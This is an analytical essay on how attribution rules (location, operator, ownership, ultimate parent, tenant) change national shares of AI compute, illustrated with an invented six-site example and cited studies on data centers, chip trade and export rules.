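| Site | Units | Host country | Operator | Tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | United States | American company | American |
| B | 12 | Ireland | Irish subsidiary of an American company | American |
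| C | 10 | Malaysia | Singapore company, 35% Chinese-owned | Chinese |
| D | 10 | United Arab Emirates | American company | American |
| E | 14 | China | Chinese company | Chinese |
| F | 4 | France | French company | French |

An American and an Emirati company each own half of D. At the other sites the operator owns the chips, and Singaporean investors hold the remaining 65% of the company at C. Five attribution rules give these national totals:

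| Attribution rule | US | China | Singapore | Ireland | Malaysia | UAE | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 50 | 14 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Operator's place of incorporation | 60 | 14 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ownership, split by stake | 67 | 17.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Operator's ultimate parent, 50% test | 72 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Tenant | 72 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

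The American share rises from 50 to 72 depending on how the same chips are classified. Counting by incorporation adds D, which an American company runs directly, but leaves out B, whose operator is legally Irish. Counting by ownership stake attributes B to the Irish subsidiary's American parent, so it adds all of B but only half of D, for a total of 50 + 12 + 5 = 67. Counting by the operator's ultimate parent adds both sites in full, which gives 72.

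China's share depends entirely on how site C is classified. The Chinese shareholder owns 35% of the company, so a count by stake gives China 3.5 of the 10 units, and a 50% control test gives it none. A control threshold of one third would give China all 10 units and a total of 24, the same as in the count by tenant. A stake of this size is realistic, since GDS held 35.6% of DayOne for much of 2025.

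The United States has about 3 times as much AI compute as China by tenant and 5 times as much by ultimate parent. Comparing the American share by location (50%) with the Chinese share by tenant (24%) would wrongly give a ratio of about 2 to 1, and the mistake would be easy to miss because the two shares add up to less than 100%. Malaysia has a tenth of the world's compute by location and none under any other rule.

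### Sites, money, megawatts and chips

Even under the same rule, the choice of unit can change the result. If the six sites were counted equally, the United States would have one of them by location, the same as China, and three by ultimate parent.

The choice between counting facilities and measuring their capacity makes a large difference in real data too. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, gives both measures for supercomputers and for co-location data centers, which rent space to customers with their own servers. The United States had 175 of the 500 supercomputers on the June 2025 Top500 list, or 35%, but about half of their capacity. It had 26% of co-location data centers but nearly 40% of their megawatts, while China had 11% of the data centers and 7% of the megawatts. Counting sites therefore understates the American share and, at least for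 co-location, overstates China's. Richardson and colleagues' investment figures show that weighting by money has a similar effect on American companies abroad.

China's share of the world's AI compute is larger when measured in power than in H100e. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections about Europe's place in AI, puts it at around 11% in gigawatts. That figure comes from Epoch AI's ownership data, in which China has just over 5% in H100e. China's less efficient chips explain at least some of the gap. Part of it could also arise if the 11% includes Epoch AI's optional estimate of smuggled chips, which would raise China's share in H100e to about 9%.

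The type of arithmetic used to measure performance also affects the national figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives China 15% of 16-bit operations, about a fifth of the American total. Measured in H100e, the same study puts American systems at 850,000 and Chinese ones at 110,000, or about an eighth of the American total. China's total is probably lower relative to America's in H100e because many chips in the Chinese systems don't support 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly halves their H100e. One table in the study uses a different definition of H100e, based only on 16-bit performance.

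### Planned sites, running sites and new chips

Suppose the owners of D announce 40 more units in the United Arab Emirates, with the same American operator. If the count includes planned sites, the world total rises to 140 units, with 50 each located in the Emirates and the United States. The American share falls from 50% to 36% by location but rises from 72% to 80% by ultimate parent.

Richardson and colleagues include both existing and planned projects in their $360 billion figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts only confirmed, operating systems in its national shares. In *GPU Clusters*, the public version of the same data, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) record whether each system is running and how certain they are that it exists. Federal Reserve staff chart existing clusters separately from those planned up to 2030. They leave China out of the second chart because they have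 too little information, so shares calculated from it would be too high for every other country.

Planned projects also run into trouble more often in some countries than in others. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious trouble for 30% of projects in Malaysia, 27% in Ireland and 10% in India, though some of the difference may come from how closely the local press follows data centers. Europe 2031 compares almost 24 gigawatts of announced capacity in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil with a projected 21 gigawatts for Europe in 2031. If about one in nine of the announced gigawatts were never built, those six countries would fall behind Europe. Europe 2031 acknowledges this risk but still predicts that the world outside the United States, China and Europe will end up ahead of Europe, partly because of planned sites in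 countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan. Planned capacity belongs on a separate line unless analysts give each project a probability of being built.

Another choice is between all the chips a country has accumulated and the chips it received recently. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If growth were always at that rate, the last year's sales would make up

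1 − (1 ÷ 2.5) = 0.6

or 60% of all the compute ever sold. A country's share of the stock therefore follows its share of sales quite closely, but with a delay. If the United States kept receiving 78% of new compute, as it did in the first half of 2026, its share of the stock would rise from 72% to about 76% in a year:

(0.4 × 72) + (0.6 × 78) = 75.6

Counting recent sales instead of the existing stock of compute raises the American share today. If a country's purchases had just been cut off, its share of recent sales would fall immediately, while its share of the stock might barely change for a year.

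A delay between delivery and use has a similar effect. At the same growth rate, the stock of delivered chips is about 26% larger than three months earlier. If chips take three months to install, an estimate of running capacity will be about a fifth lower than an estimate of deliveries for the same company. This gap distorts any comparison that takes one country's figure from sales records and another's from working data centers.

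### Cloud regions and private clusters

The cloud census by Hawkins and colleagues omits private clusters. Suppose a company like Meta uses half of site A as a private cluster. A cloud-only count then has 75 units, and 25 of them, or 33%, are in the United States. China's share rises from 14% to 19%, although its chips haven't changed.

Lists of clusters cover some private systems much better than others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. It probably covers government systems better than company systems, because governments are more open about their projects. This raises the share of any country whose compute is mostly in the public sector. It could partly explain why China's share on the list went from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% in early 2022, then to 15% in March 2025. Pilz and his coauthors weren't sure whether the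 2022 peak was real.

Trade statistics for cloud services give a third picture. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplied 87% of the world's cloud computing exports from 2016 to 2021, while China's share rose from 1% to 6%. But American cloud exports in 2023 were only $8.3 billion, equal to 4% of the revenue of the three largest cloud companies. Most of the remaining revenue presumably comes from sales to American customers and from foreign subsidiaries' sales within their own countries, neither of which counts as exports. The 87% therefore covers only exports, which are a small part of the cloud business, and it includes services unrelated to AI.

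### Hong Kong, Macau and the European Union

National figures also depend on whether a dataset counts Hong Kong as part of China. *GPU Clusters* counts Hong Kong systems as Chinese and anonymizes them along with those on the mainland, so outsiders can't separate the two. Epoch AI's ownership data count only mainland buyers as Chinese, so a chip bought by a Hong Kong company would not be included in China's total.

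Counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China probably has a small effect on data center capacity figures but a very large one on trade figures. Hong Kong re-exported $124 billion of chips of all kinds to the mainland between January and May 2026, about 52% of the mainland's $239 billion of chip imports, according to The Next Web (2026), which cites Bloomberg. An analyst who treated Hong Kong as a separate economy and forgot to subtract re-exports would count $363 billion of imports instead of $239 billion, and would attribute about a third of the total to Hong Kong. Combining Hong Kong with the mainland avoids this double counting and also suits research on smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to "Hong Kong and China". A count that excluded Hong Kong would miss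 some of them.

Macau has far less trade and matters mainly because the American headquarters rule names it. A count that leaves Macau out of China would miss any buyer there that the rule covers.

Counting the European Union as a single country changes the ranking. In the invented world, Ireland and France together have 16 units by location, which puts the EU ahead of China. Counted separately, Ireland is third and France last. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts the EU both ways. Its chart of shares over time includes only countries that at some point had more than 3% of the total, which leaves out most EU members. A later chart gives the whole EU 50,000 H100e, less than half of China's total and about a seventeenth of the US total.

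Fewer companies also count as foreign when countries are grouped into a bloc. If a French company took over site B, Ireland would still have a foreign operator, but the EU would have a domestic one. Whether national or bloc figures are more useful depends on who makes the decision. Trade and cloud rules are largely made in Brussels, while national governments control the police and usually the grid. Liu and Turobov list the EU and the OECD separately from their members, which is useful, but adding all the entries together would count some countries more than once. "Europe" usually means a larger group than the EU because it includes Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

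### Companies that change nationality

Suppose the Chinese shareholder at site C owned 55% of the Singapore company until last year, when it sold 20 percentage points. Measured by ultimate parent, China's share would have fallen from 24 to 14 on the day of the sale. On a chart, it would look as if China had lost two fifths of its compute.

An analyst can record each company's nationality at each date, which produces the sudden fall, or apply today's nationality to every year, which gives a smooth line but makes it appear that China never had the 10 units. The first method is more accurate for questions about who could give orders at the time. The second is better for measuring growth, as long as a note on the chart explains the method.

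Richardson and colleagues' data show how easily a company's current nationality can be applied to its older projects by accident. The projects date back as far as 2008, but the default list of operators gives each company only one nationality. It pairs the data center operator Raxio with Roha Group and treats both as American. If Roha sold its stake to a non-American buyer, updating the list would change the nationality of every Raxio project, including those that had an American owner when they opened.

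Moving a company's headquarters has the same effect on the national figures as selling a stake. If a company moves its headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore, a count by headquarters moves all its chips to Singapore's total, but a count by location doesn't change. China's share by headquarters therefore falls whenever a Chinese company moves abroad, and its share by tenant falls too if tenants are assigned by headquarters. ByteDance's chips in Johor count as Chinese only because the analyst still classifies ByteDance as Chinese.

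### A table of hosts and parents

A single percentage for each country hides all of these choices. A better report would cross the host country with the operator's ultimate parent, give tenants their own column, and keep a row for what nobody knows. For the six sites it looks like this:

| Ultimate parent | In US | In Ireland | In Malaysia | In UAE | In China | In France | Total by parent | Total by tenant |
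|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 24 |
| Singapore | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total by location** | 50 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 100 | 100 |

The bottom row counts units by location, and the last two columns count them by parent and by tenant. The cells in between show where these counts differ. Of the 72 American units, 22 are abroad and so are also subject to another country's law enforcement. Chinese companies run 14 units and use 24, so they must rent at least 10 from foreign providers. The table omits the Emirati company's half of D, so a joint venture needs a note giving the owners' stakes.

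The unknown row is empty because the sites are invented, but in a real table it would be large. Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 25% of the value of AI projects outside the United States. If their shares held for the 18% of AI compute outside both the United States and China, American operators would have about 10 percentage points, domestic operators 3.4 and unknown operators 4.5.

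Much more of the tenant column would be unknown. The five American developers that Epoch AI tracks used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 31% of the world total, and China used roughly 15%. That leaves more than half of the total without an identified user, though many of the missing users are probably the hyperscalers and their American customers.

Compute with unknown owners can be a small share of the world total and still change one country's figure a lot. Megaspeed, whose owners "may have ties" to China according to C4ADS, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. At the World Bank's price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell chip, that would buy at most about 150,000 chips, or 380,000 H100e. This is under 2% of the world's compute, but a third of what Chinese companies officially own. An analyst who counted it as Chinese would also have to check for double counting, because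 Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips already includes an allowance for Megaspeed.

### Matching the question to the count

Most disagreements over national shares would go away if people first said what they wanted to know. The last column shows the result of each count for the six sites.

| Question | Count to use | Answer in the six-site world |
|---|---|---|
| How much power will data centers take from Ireland's grid? | Location, in megawatts, running and planned | Site B |
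| Whose police could seize the Malaysian chips? | Location, running sites only | Malaysia's, 10 units |
| How much compute could Washington reach through American operators or its own territory? | Location plus operator's ultimate parent, each site once | 72 |
| Who earns the profits? | Ownership, split by stake | US 67, China 17.5 |
| How much compute can Chinese labs use this year? | Tenant | 24 |
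| How much would they keep if they lost foreign rentals? | Tenant, at sites in China | 14 |
| How much of the EU's compute has a European operator? | Ultimate parent, within EU locations | 4 of 16 |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that data on these systems can help with planning the grid and judging how competitive a country is in AI. Classifying systems by location works well for grid planning but poorly for judging competitiveness, since site B does more for an American company's position in AI than for an Irish one's.

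A government that wants to know where a local startup can rent AI chips without sending its data abroad needs a count of countries, which ITPro reports from the Oxford census as 33. Those countries' share of world capacity hardly matters for that question. Identifying which countries are short of compute requires comparing capacity with population. The World Bank calculates that low- and middle-income countries other than China have 65% of the world's people and 16% of its co-location capacity.

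Estimates of American influence also depend on how much involvement counts. American companies operate 56% of AI projects abroad by value, but play some role, such as supplying hardware or money, in 93%. The 56% figure is the right one for questions about orders to an operator, while the 93% figure better indicates how many projects would be disrupted if American suppliers withdrew.

Policies often need more than one count. Under the US rule of November 2026, for example, the license requirements for Site C depend on its location, tenant and owner. New advanced chips for the site would need a license because Malaysia is one of the five countries that BIS named. They would also need one because of the Chinese tenant, if it rented the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. If an American company bought the site and kept the tenant, the location requirement would no longer apply as long as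 the exporter reported its shipments, but the tenant requirement would remain.

It is reasonable for BIS to be suspicious of data centers that don't answer questions about their customers, because a regulator can refuse a license until it gets an answer. But treating the unknown row of a statistic the same way would mean counting compute as Chinese only because data are missing.

A few sites don't fit even the better table. Estonia keeps a backup of its government's data on its own servers in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the facility the same rights as an embassy. A count by location puts those servers in Luxembourg, but Luxembourg's police generally can't enter without Estonia's permission. The amount of compute is trivial, but if countries started making similar agreements for AI data centers, the table would need another column showing who has legal authority over the building.
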